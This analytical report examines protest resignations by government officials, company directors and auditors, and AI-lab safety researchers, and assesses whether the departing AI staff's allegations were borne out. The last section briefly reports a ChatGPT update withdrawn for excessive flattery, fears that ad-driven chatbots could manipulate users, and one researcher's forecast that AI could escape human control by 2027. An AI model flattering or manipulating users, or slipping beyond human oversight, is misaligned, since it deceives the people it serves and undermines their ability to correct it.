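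Nobody knows how many of the 110 extra leavers objected to the new president's policies. Some probably left because they had lost influence, and others because they had better offers. But if only a quarter left over a policy disagreement, they would still outnumber the 21 full-time career civil servants whom Clark found protesting in all of Trump's first term. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that silent resignations are more common than public ones, even among people with strong views about policy.

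Officials can still have influence after they leave. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, an April 2026 conference paper, uses LinkedIn profiles and indicates that federal employees motivated by policy move disproportionately to non-profit organisations, where they keep working on policy.

### Why dissenters stay, or go quietly

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States went to war in Vietnam. He and several colleagues had doubts about the war, but hardly anyone resigned over it in public. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) tried to explain why.

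His best-known answer is the "effectiveness trap". An official's influence depends on a reputation for being effective, and losing arguments in front of powerful people damages that reputation most. So the official gives way on one issue to keep his influence for the next. He reasons the same way each time, and never reaches the issue he was saving his influence for. Resigning looks even worse, because it gives up even the small chance of preventing "a few bad things".

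Thomson also described how the administration made dissenters comfortable. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to speak. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues could feel that they had listened, while the war kept escalating. Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove". He also acknowledged that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet or left.

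Some doubters ended up defending the policy, because their doubts made them good at talking to critics. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working day on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried and failed to add a question mark to the title. Career diplomats were also cautious because they remembered how Senate committees had publicly attacked colleagues who reported frankly from China in the 1940s. Thomson thought, as Weisband and Franck did a few years later, that American officials stayed partly because, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, they had no seat in the legislature to return to.

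This is one insider's account, and Ball gave explanations of his own. He told Weisband and Franck that Vietnam took up perhaps 5% of his time and wasn't his responsibility. Shortly before his death, he said that if he had hinted at resigning, Johnson would have leaked to the press that Ball was incompetent and on his way out (quoted in The American Conservative's *Quitting Time?*, 2026). Ball may have believed all of this at different times, but the fact that he never settled on one reason shows how hard it is to infer why an official stayed silent.

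Charles Frankel's departure is just as hard to interpret. An assistant secretary of state, he resigned in November 1967 with a letter saying only that he wished to return to private life. His associates told reporters that the war dismayed him, but that he was more bothered by Congress's refusal to fund his programme of cultural attachés, according to *Official Resigns in Dismay*, a newspaper report from that month. Weisband and Franck criticised him for leaving over Vietnam without saying so. He replied that he had other work to do, and left when he found that he couldn't do it.

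Hopes of returning can also keep people quiet. Jill Rutter, who quit as press secretary to the British finance minister Gordon Brown in 1997, turned down an invitation to testify to a parliamentary committee because she thought she might want to work in government again. She told this to Alexandra Hall Hall, a British diplomat who did speak publicly about her own resignation. Hall Hall's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* describes how she left a 33-year career in December 2019. Her job at the embassy in Washington was to explain Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, to Americans, and she had come to believe that her government wanted her to tell "half-truths" about it.

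Hall Hall hesitated for months. She worried about letting down her colleagues and being replaced by someone with fewer scruples, and she wasn't sure that an unelected official should defy an elected government. She resigned anyway, apparently because she thought the instructions breached her duty of integrity as a civil servant and because she had to say the words herself. Ball, by contrast, could tell himself that Vietnam was somebody else's responsibility.

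Clark's cases follow a similar pattern. The senior diplomat at the American embassy in Beijing resigned in 2017 rather than deliver formal notice that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement. In many of the letters Clark read, officials say they want to avoid taking part, to dissociate themselves, or to admit that staying had become futile. This is the "clean hands" motive in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model. People with that motive get what they want by leaving, so it would be odd to call their resignations failures because the policy survived. Hall Hall never expected to stop Britain leaving the European Union, which happened eight weeks after she sent her letter.

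### What followed seven well-known protests

Other officials who resign do want the policy to change. Eric Rubin, a former American ambassador who spoke to Hall Hall, thinks they are nearly always disappointed. In his view, they become a "One Day Wonder", with some news coverage and perhaps an invitation to speak at a think tank. Several famous cases support his view.

Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed a plan to rescue American hostages in Iran by force. While the decision was still open, he told Carter privately that he would resign whether or not the raid succeeded. The threat had no visible effect, and Carter went ahead. The raid failed in April 1980, eight servicemen died, and Vance's resignation became public a few days later. Carter never attempted another rescue, and the hostages came home in January 1981 after negotiations, the approach Vance had preferred. But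 the raid's failure is enough to explain that outcome, even without Vance's resignation.

Robin Cook had better conditions for a protest than any American official. He was a former foreign secretary and the minister in charge of government business in the House of Commons, and he could still speak and vote there after leaving the government. He resigned on 17 March 2003 because he would not support an invasion of Iraq without international agreement or public support at home. Members applauded his speech, but the next day they approved the war by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion began that week. The main opposition party supported the war, so a rebellion within Cook's own party could not have stopped it. Rubin says the Americans who resigned over Iraq also had no effect on the decision.

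Four State Department officials resigned in 1992 and 1993 because they thought the United States was doing too little to stop Serb attacks on civilians in Bosnia. Rubin, who agreed with much of their criticism, stayed and signed an internal memo with twelve colleagues in 1993. After the memo leaked, the secretary of state met the signatories and told them he had already considered their arguments. Neither the resignations nor the memo changed policy that year. NATO began a sustained bombing campaign in August 1995, the month after Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The resigners may have helped to keep Congress's attention on Bosnia, and Congress had voted that summer to lift an arms embargo on the country, but the two-year delay and the massacre make it hard to credit them with much of the change.

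Josh Paul, who worked on arms transfers at the State Department, resigned in October 2023 over the supply of weapons that Israel was using in Gaza. The Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Resign or Remain* (2024) noted that military aid was still flowing three months later, although the administration had urged Israel to reduce civilian casualties. Some of the funding was tied to commitments dating from the late-1970s peace agreements between Israel and Egypt, which no single official could undo. Several more officials resigned in the following months. In May 2024 the administration held back one shipment of heavy bombs because of a planned assault on Rafah, but most other aid continued. By then Joe Biden also faced pressure from members of his own party and campus protests, so even this small change had several possible causes.

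The next case had a more mixed result. In February 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Emil Bove, ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, refused and resigned, and at least six other prosecutors left within days. They wanted the case to continue. Ryan Crosswell, who resigned from another section of the department, later testified that a senior official had told his section to find two people willing to sign the request for dismissal. He said the official had hinted at promotion for those who agreed and punishment if nobody did. One prosecutor came forward, which was enough for the department to file the request.

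In April 2025, Judge Dale Ho permanently dismissed the charges. The department had asked for a dismissal that would let it bring them again, and the ruling deprived the administration of a hold over a mayor whose help it wanted with immigration enforcement. Sassoon's letter setting out her objections was public by then, but an outside lawyer whom Ho had appointed also recommended a permanent dismissal, so the judge might have ruled the same way if she had simply been overruled. The prosecutors lost on their main demand, but they may have helped limit what the department gained.

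Defenders of protest resignation most often cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. Richard Nixon wanted to remove Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking White House tape recordings in the Watergate investigation. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, resigned rather than fire Cox, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Robert Bork, the third in line, fired Cox that evening. But within weeks Nixon had surrendered tapes, a new special prosecutor had taken over, and the House of Representatives had begun an impeachment inquiry. Nixon left office in August 1974.

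Shapiro accepts that the resignations helped to bring this about, but notes that Richardson resigned to keep a narrow promise to a Senate committee that he would not fire Cox without cause. In the preceding week, Richardson had taken part in attempts to make Cox accept compromises that would have limited Cox's access to further evidence. Bork also objected to the firing and considered resigning, but he stayed, partly because Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to and because he feared that every other senior official would follow him out. He then kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski, so the investigation survived because of his decision to stay as well as the resignations. Cox's dismissal would probably have caused an outcry even without the resignations, and a court had already ordered Nixon to hand over tapes.

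In July 2022, a mass resignation from the British government achieved its aim in two days. Two senior ministers, Sajid Javid and Rishi Sunak, resigned on the evening of 5 July, after the prime minister's office gave a false account of what Boris Johnson knew about complaints of sexual misconduct against a colleague. About 60 ministers and parliamentary aides had resigned by 7 July, when Johnson agreed to step down as party leader. He was already weak, since 148 of his party's members of Parliament had voted to remove him a month earlier, and he might not have lasted the year anyway. But he insisted on staying until he could no longer fill the vacant posts, so it is hard to explain the timing of his departure without the resignations.

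Protest resignations differ from the ministerial resignations that political scientists have usually studied. In *The Corrective Effect of Ministerial Resignations on Government Popularity*, Torun Dewan and Keith Dowding (2005) examined scandals and policy failures in postwar British governments that led to calls for a minister to resign. They found that these episodes reduced a government's popularity on average, and that it recovered if the minister resigned. Most of those ministers were themselves accused of a fault, so their resignations removed some of the blame from the government, which a protest resignation does not do. The finding therefore gives no reason to expect a protest resignation to help a government in the polls, and it has no bearing on whether policy changes.

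### What the successes share

The table compares the seven cases on three features that might explain their results.

| Case | How many left | What the leavers could withhold | Outside body with power to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate, 1973 | 2 | Little, since Bork carried out the order | Congress and the courts, which acted | Failed that night, largely succeeded within weeks |
| Iran raid, 1980 | 1 | Nothing the raid needed | None in time | Failed |
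| Bosnia, 1992–93 | 4 | Nothing | Congress, which acted two years later | No early effect |
| Iraq, 2003 | Cook and a few others | A few votes | The House of Commons, which backed the war | Failed |
| Johnson, 2022 | About 60 | Enough people to run departments | Johnson's parliamentary party | Succeeded in two days |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Several | Nothing | Congress, which kept funding aid | Little effect |
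| Adams, 2025 | At least 10 | A signature, briefly | A judge, who acted | Failed on the main demand |

Resigning in large numbers helps only if the employer runs out of substitutes. Johnson needed around a hundred people to run a government and could not find them. The Justice Department needed only one signature, so it could proceed despite ten resignations because one colleague agreed to sign. Group resignations can even make things easier for the employer. Six members of a presidential council on HIV and AIDS resigned together in June 2017, and six months later Trump fired all the remaining members.

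Israeli politics offers a clearer test of the power to withhold something, because a party that leaves a coalition takes its votes with it, while most officials who resign have nothing comparable to withhold. Even so, the Israel Democracy Institute found that only a few party exits led directly to the end of a government. One exception came in 1991 and 1992, when three small right-wing parties left Yitzhak Shamir's coalition. Their departure brought down the government because it reduced the coalition to 59 of the 120 seats in parliament, short of a majority.

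An outside body can make up for that weakness if it has the authority to intervene and some willingness to use it. In 1973 the opposition party controlled Congress, and the courts were already demanding the tapes. In 2003 the House of Commons had the authority to stop the war but chose to support it. A resignation can give such a body information or an occasion to act, but it is unlikely to make an unwilling body act.

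Seven cases chosen for their different outcomes can't establish any of this, let alone a success rate. Famous cases are also a poor sample. People remember Richardson and Ruckelshaus partly because Nixon fell, while fewer remember that William Jennings Bryan resigned as secretary of state in 1915 because he thought Woodrow Wilson was abandoning neutrality. The United States entered the First World War two years later. A fair test would require taking a complete list such as Clark's, recording what each person demanded, and following every dispute to its end.

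Such a test would still miss the threats to resign that worked. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign if George W. Bush renewed a surveillance programme they considered illegal, and Bush changed the programme. In January 2021 Trump planned to replace the acting attorney general with someone who would help him overturn the election he had lost, but he gave up the plan after the department's other appointees said they would all resign. These threats are better evidence of influence than most actual resignations, because in each case the president reversed a specific decision while the threat was pending. Both threats also came from groups of senior officials whom the president could not have replaced without a scandal.

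The threat of resignation carried much less leverage later that month. At least 23 of Trump's appointees resigned after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, but his term had only two weeks left, so they gave up little work by leaving. Observers told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the departures might have contributed to his condemnation of the violence on 7 January, though he was also facing calls for his removal from many other people.

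An official who gets what she wants by threatening to resign keeps her job, so she doesn't appear in studies of resignations. Some of those who do resign, like Vance, have already made a threat that failed. These studies therefore include too many disputes in which the employer had decided not to give way, and they probably understate how much influence hard-to-replace staff have because they could leave.

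## What do resignations by company directors and auditors predict?

Research on protest resignations in government lacks complete lists of departures, a problem that research on company boards mostly avoids. Each year, a company whose shares trade on an American exchange publishes a proxy statement, which names all its directors. By comparing one year's names with the next, researchers can find every departure, including those of directors who left quietly, and then check court records, corrected accounts and share prices for later trouble.

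Most of this research concerns independent directors, who supervise managers on behalf of shareholders and have no other tie to the company. They see confidential information, and few depend on the post for a living. Researchers have examined whether a departure predicts trouble, whether directors give their real reasons and whether the company changes afterwards. The evidence is strongest on prediction and weakest on change.

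### What companies must disclose

American companies report important events on Form 8-K, a public notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov (2024) explain Item 5.02 of the form, which covers directors. A company has four business days to report that a director has left. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances it believes led to the resignation and give the director a copy. A director who thinks the description is wrong can reply by letter, and the company must file that letter within two business days. If there was no disagreement, the company need only report the departure and its date.

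The company therefore writes the first account of the dispute, and the director may choose not to correct it. Until August 2004, companies had to disclose a disagreement only if the director asked them to. The new rule made disputes look more common. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, point out that in one collection of disputed resignations from 1995 to 2006, more than 42% came from the last two years. Disagreements on boards can't have increased that much so quickly.

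Item 4.01 covers auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. The company must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and must report any serious disagreement over accounting or the scope of the audit in the previous two financial years. It must also ask the auditor to write a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees with the company's account. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn both sides' accounts when an auditor leaves than when a director does.

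### Does an unexpected departure predict trouble?

The most informative study is *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015), later published in the *Review of Financial Studies*. It covers 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010. Many of those directors had reached retirement age. To exclude such cases, Fahlenbrach and colleagues estimated each director's chance of staying another year from age, other jobs, meeting attendance, committee seats and the company's recent performance. They called a departure a surprise if the director had a better than 75% chance of staying. About 30% of departures were surprises.

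They then compared companies that had unexpectedly lost a director with companies that had not, allowing for differences in size, profitability and other characteristics. The table shows what happened in the next 12 months.

| Event | Share of all company-years | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of published accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
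| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| A month with an extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors received badly | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

After unexpected departures, corrections and lawsuits became about a quarter more likely. Profitability also fell, and the companies' shares trailed those of companies with no departures by roughly 3% to 5% over the year. Expected departures, such as retirements, predicted none of these problems.

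These events are uncommon, so a rise of a quarter is a small absolute increase. The figures imply that about 215 of every 1,000 companies that lost a director by surprise had at least one bad event within a year, compared with about 184 of every 1,000 other companies. A surprise departure was therefore about 1.2 times as likely at a company that had a bad event within the year as at one that did not. That likelihood ratio is small, even though the departing directors had sat on the board and could question the chief executive.

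An earlier version of the study, *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010), used a different database of 30,421 departures between 1989 and 2004. It found that a surprise departure raised the probability of a correction by almost 20% and of a fraud lawsuit by 35%. The effects in the two versions are similar in size, but the samples overlap in time, so this is only a partial replication.

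Resignations amid open disputes seem to be a stronger warning. *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) examined 181 such resignations at about 80 mostly small companies. Fahlenbrach and colleagues, summarizing an early draft of the paper, report that share prices fell when the disputes became public, and that the companies performed worse the following year and were more likely to lose their stock exchange listing in later years.

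Dewally and Peck searched newspapers from 1990 to 2003 for announcements that outside directors had resigned. They compared a final sample of 52 announcements with 52 randomly chosen departures that the press did not announce. In 26 of the announcements, the director had criticised the company, given another sign of conflict or offered no reason. In the other 26, the director claimed to be too busy or cited health or family. Within six months, the shares of seven companies in the first group had stopped trading, compared with none in the other groups. Two of the seven had filed for bankruptcy, but two others had found buyers, which is often good for shareholders.

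This difference is much larger than the one Fahlenbrach and colleagues found, but investors could already see that many of these companies were struggling. More than half of the conflict group had reported a loss in the year before the resignation, compared with 8% of the companies that directors left quietly. The conflict group's shares had trailed the market by an average of 40 percentage points over 12 months, though the median gap was only 5 points. An outsider who had read the accounts would have learned less from the resignation than the raw comparison suggests.

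Auditors also tend to leave companies that are already in difficulty. Jagan and Jayanthi Krishnan's *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (1997) found that auditors typically resigned from clients with weak finances and a high risk of litigation. Susan Shu's *Auditor Resignations* (2000) also linked resignations to legal risk, but found that auditors dropped clients that no longer suited their business as well. Both studies examine why auditors resign, so they do not directly estimate how much a careful reader of the accounts would learn from a resignation. Auditors can also be sued if a client's accounts prove false, so they have reason to leave at a level of risk that would not trouble an ordinary employee.

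### Do directors foresee trouble or cause it?

A departure can predict trouble without causing it. Independent directors learn of problems before the public does, and a scandal means more meetings for them and can make them lose seats on other boards. In a 2009 survey that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to resign from a board gave worries about their liability and reputation as a reason. If directors leave because they see trouble coming, persuading them to stay would not prevent it.

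But departures could also harm the company, because a board that suddenly loses a capable member may supervise managers less well and approve worse decisions. Either explanation would account for the results in the table.

To test whether losing a director causes trouble or directors leave because they foresee it, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 independent directors who died in office. A death has nothing to do with what the director knew about the company's future, so if the loss itself causes trouble, trouble should also follow deaths. The researchers found no significant decline in profitability after deaths and no significant rise in bad events overall, and concluded that directors mostly leave because they foresee trouble.

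The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. The estimated increase in bad events after sudden deaths alone was 3.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.1-point increase the test was meant to help explain. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it can't rule out that losing a director causes harm. There was some sign of a causal effect on extreme share price falls. For corrected accounts and lawsuits, the effect after deaths was small and in the opposite direction, which supports the paper's interpretation.

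The timing also suggests that directors foresee trouble rather than cause it by leaving. According to the 2010 version of the study, lawsuits and corrections usually concern conduct that began months before anyone announced it. The director was probably still on the board when that conduct began, so the resignation could not have caused the original misconduct.

Deaths are an imperfect substitute for protest resignations because they lack the public accusation, which might itself prompt a lawsuit, alarm lenders or bring in a regulator. A study of deaths can measure the effect of losing a supervisor, but it cannot measure the effect of the accusation.

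### Do directors give their real reasons?

Companies almost never report that a director left over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings from the large American companies in the S&P 500, covering 2016 to 2024, and identified 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies attributed four of these resignations, about one in a thousand, to a disagreement.

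That figure probably understates how often directors leave openly over disagreements. The duty to describe a disagreement applies only to directors, but the total of 3,825 also includes executives. Large, established companies may also have fewer open disputes than the small ones in Agrawal and Chen's sample. But some disagreements go unreported in company filings. When the investor Peter Thiel left the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022, the filing mentioned no disagreement. News reports later said he had objected at a board meeting to the company's focus on the metaverse, its virtual reality project. Dave Morton, Tesla's chief accounting officer, quit in 2018 after less than a month, and the company's filing said he had no disagreement with its leadership or financial reporting. Reports soon afterwards said he had felt that Elon Musk and other executives ignored his concerns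 about taking the company private.

Even when a company did report a disagreement, the dispute was often already public, so investors learned little from the filing that they could not have read in a newspaper.

Directors have several reasons to keep quiet. Other boards may avoid someone with a reputation as a troublemaker, and directors who own shares lose money if the price falls. Many also have friends on the board. Directors may also face legal risk for resigning. Eckstein and Granov describe a Delaware case about Puda Coal, whose chairman had allegedly transferred most of the company's assets to himself. Three independent directors reported the alleged transfers but resigned instead of suing to recover the assets, leaving the chairman as the only director. In 2013 the judge refused to dismiss a claim that they had breached their duty to shareholders by leaving. The judge did not find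 them liable, but the ruling gave directors at troubled companies a reason to ask a lawyer before resigning.

Bar-Hava, Huang, Segal and Segal sorted about 900 director departures between 2004 and 2007 into four groups by the reason given. Their working paper, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, reports that resignations as a whole preceded poor performance, but that the stated reason did not predict how poor it would be. All four groups had a higher risk of later lawsuits. If stated reasons were reliable, citing a disagreement should be a worse sign than citing a busy schedule, but disagreements are so rare in filings that the study may have had too few to detect a difference.

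The published version, *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018), adds that directors tend to give harmless reasons that nobody can check. Investors seem to suspect this, since share prices fall on average after such resignations, but not by enough to reflect what happens to the companies afterwards. Fahlenbrach and colleagues similarly found that prices fell by only 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcement of a surprise departure, much less than the later underperformance. Directors cited a disagreement with management in only two of the surprise departures in that part of their sample.

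Dewally and Peck take a more favourable view of directors' stated reasons. Share prices fell by about 3% over the four days around announcements of resignations they classed as conflicts, but did not fall when directors said they were busy. Most directors who claimed to be busy did have demanding jobs, and there was little sign that they were covering for bad managers. However, seven of the 26 directors or groups in the conflict category had given no reason. Dewally and Peck put them there partly because share prices had fallen after their announcements, so the difference in price reactions is partly a result of how the cases were sorted. The sample was also limited to resignations that attracted press coverage, so it probably includes the most open disputes.

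The reason a company gives for a director's resignation may be true but incomplete. In October 2008 the chairmen of Vodafone and Nokia both left Ford's board, and Ford said they had heavy responsibilities elsewhere. Fahlenbrach and colleagues open their 2010 paper with this case because the departures revived doubts about Ford's stability. Both men were undoubtedly busy, but the American car industry was also close to collapse. Ford later avoided bankruptcy, unlike General Motors and Chrysler, so an outsider who took the departures as a sign that Ford was about to fail would have been wrong.

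An openly stated disagreement can also have little to do with a company's most serious problem. Nikki Haley, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, left Boeing's board in March 2020 because she opposed the company's request for government aid during the pandemic, as Corporate Board Member's *When Resigning, Keep Board Discord Confidental* recounts. She was protesting the use of public money, not aircraft safety, although regulators had by then grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for a year after two crashes that killed 346 people.

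### Does the company change afterwards?

Only Dewally and Peck offer much evidence on this. In the year after the resignation, 58% of companies in the conflict group replaced their chief executive or another top manager, compared with 33% where the director had claimed to be busy and 4% where the director had left quietly. The directors who left quietly are a poor comparison, since they averaged 64 years old and were mostly retiring from companies that were doing well. Those who claimed to be busy are a fairer one, but with only 26 announcements in each group, the difference between 58% and 33% is barely significant.

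Dewally and Peck think public criticism forced the remaining directors to act. They acknowledge that a director might instead have left because a change of management was coming, or might have been the person blocking it. Companies with falling profits replace their managers even when nobody protests.

After the resignations, 35% of the conflict group adopted new defences against a hostile takeover, compared with 8% of the busy group and 6% of the quiet group. These defences usually make it harder for shareholders to remove managers. The difference disappeared once Dewally and Peck allowed for other company characteristics, so the resignations may not have caused it.

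Share prices give limited support to the idea that public criticism helped. Companies in the conflict group beat the market by an average of 28 percentage points in the six months after the resignation, but after 12 months the lead had shrunk to 4 points and was no longer significant. The early gain may have been an ordinary rebound after a bad year. The method also overstates the gain, because Dewally and Peck assumed that shares that had stopped trading matched the market in the missing months, although shareholders in a bankrupt company usually lose nearly everything.

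### What transfers to AI developers

Item 5.02 applies to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has applied to Anthropic since the stock market debut that Compton reported in November 2026. If a director of either company resigned over a disagreement about AI safety, the company would have to disclose that within four business days. Apart from directors, the rule covers only a few of the most senior executives, not the head of an alignment team, and the company need not give a reason for an executive's departure. A safety researcher has no comparable duty to explain a resignation, and no official file contains both the researcher's account and the company's.

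Outsiders therefore know mainly about the AI staff who chose to speak. The board studies suggest this gap is serious, because Fahlenbrach and colleagues found their warning signs largely in departures that nobody had explained as a protest. At an AI developer, the equivalent of a surprise departure might be a mid-career safety researcher leaving shortly before a large block of shares vests, with no new job and only a friendly farewell note. That might be as informative as an angry letter from someone colleagues had long expected to leave. A polite reason should not reassure outsiders much, since companies whose departing directors gave one also had a higher risk of lawsuits.

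The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI safety staff. Safety researchers may know more than directors about the systems they test, because they work on them every day, while a board meets only about a dozen times a year. But they see less of the company as a whole, and some object to the technology itself, so their departures may be weaker evidence of how well their employer is run. Directors have a strong selfish reason to leave before a scandal, which helps make their departures predictive, but it is unknown whether AI researchers feel the same pressure. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 is therefore only a rough guide, but it is a reason to doubt that one unexplained exit from an AI developer reveals much.

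The study would be hard to repeat for AI developers. A researcher would need a yearly list of safety staff, which the companies don't publish, though professional networking sites could supply a partial one. Deciding what counts as trouble would be harder. When a company corrects its accounts, it admits on a known date that its earlier figures were wrong, and investors agree that this is bad. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Counting published incidents would make developers that investigate themselves thoroughly look worse, and whether a developer has broken a safety commitment is often a matter of interpretation.

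There are also too few AI developers for a study to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the board data. It would need roughly 2,600 company-years with a surprise departure and as many without. Six developers observed from 2020 to 2026 provide about 40 company-years in total.

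## What have departing AI staff alleged, and has it been borne out?

Outsiders don't have records like those used in the board studies, so they have to assess departing AI staff's allegations one at a time. How much they can verify depends on the kind of claim.

Documents or witnesses can confirm a specific fact, such as a company's broken promise of computing power. Outsiders can confirm a description of its culture only with several first-hand accounts or a series of decisions that favoured the same priority. Only later events can confirm a forecast of danger. An objection to a strategy or product may rest on facts, but it is mainly a judgement about what the company ought to do. Most resignation statements mix these kinds of claim, so evidence that confirms one sentence may be irrelevant to the next.

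### Leike on computing power and "shiny products"

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over four years. Leike resigned ten months later. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His better-known line, which Lichtenberg quotes, was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

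OpenAI could settle the complaint about computing power by checking its own records. Leike did not say in his posts that the company had broken its promise, but Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. His sources were about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work.

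OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". In August 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved Leike's team, Altman described the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That version is easier to satisfy because routine product testing might count towards it.

The shortage was probably real, because several people described it and Altman did not deny it. That does not necessarily mean OpenAI broke its promise, because it had until 2027 to supply the full amount, but dissolving the team made it hard to believe it would do so.

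Leike's remark about shiny products describes a culture, but the best evidence for it concerns a single launch. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. The model came out the day before Leike announced he was leaving. The report fits his description well, but it relied largely on unnamed staff, and a company can put products first and still test them adequately.

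### Kokotajlo and Brundage on readiness

Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also made one allegation that outsiders could check. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India with an unreleased OpenAI model, without waiting for approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at first but later acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the board's approval.

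Microsoft admitted that Kokotajlo's claim about India was true just after denying it, which is about the strongest corroboration possible. But the admission confirms a lapse by Microsoft and is little evidence about OpenAI's readiness for much more powerful systems. In the same interview, Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. His accuracy about India is a reason to trust his accounts of what he witnessed, but it doesn't show that he is good at forecasting catastrophe.

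Brundage, who had led the team advising OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote in October 2024 that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for it, and that the world wasn't either. But he added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that being unready now was different from being on course to be unready when it mattered. Headlines tended to omit both qualifications. OpenAI wished him well and did not dispute his statement.

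Nobody can precisely judge Brundage's claim about readiness, because he did not name a test that a ready company would pass, but later statements from other developers support it. In 2026 Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If Anthropic still had no plan two years later, Brundage was very likely right about the whole industry in 2024.

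### Sharma on values, Hitzig on advertisements

Sharma's letter of February 2026 doesn't name a decision, a model or a manager, and it contains nothing else an outsider could check. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". American Bazaar took this as a hint that Anthropic's conduct differs from its public statements about safety. That is a fair reading, but Sharma also said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large.

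Sharma's letter contained no specific allegation for Anthropic to answer. Almost any compromise that later comes to light, at Anthropic or any other company, would seem to fit it. Sharma had led a safeguards research team, so he may well have had particular cases in mind and withheld them out of discretion or because of his contract. Readers can learn little from the letter except that a senior researcher was unhappy, which his departure already suggested.

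Hitzig was much more specific. She left OpenAI the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so nobody needed her word that the advertisements existed. She argued that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent", as BBC News quoted her.

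OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but thought later versions would not, because the revenue would give the company a strong reason to override them, as she believed had happened at Facebook. Evidence that OpenAI had loosened its rules to earn more would support her prediction, while several years of compliance would count against it.

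She also feared that OpenAI was already eroding its principles to keep people using the product. An earlier episode gives this some support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. That happened before the advertisements, so it shows that the temptation existed without them, but not that advertising made it worse.

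### What Coxon said about OpenAI and Anthropic

In seven short posts on 8 September 2026, Coxon described two cultures, made several forecasts and objected to a strategy. He reported hardly any specific events.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get to superintelligence first. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press but express fear in private.

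Jacob Coxon forecast that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. He told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Because he said "could", an uneventful 2027 would not strictly prove him wrong.

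Coxon objected to the strategy because he thought a private company should not decide on its own to enter what insiders call the "endgame". He thought rushing to solve alignment would be justified only if there were extraordinary confidence that no better course was available. He was hopeful about agreements between American developers, but thought that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

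*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his complaint as safety work being too weak for the competitive pressure around it, and stresses that he did not accuse either company of faking that work. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, so his charge that neither company was "acting responsibly" must be a judgement on the race itself.

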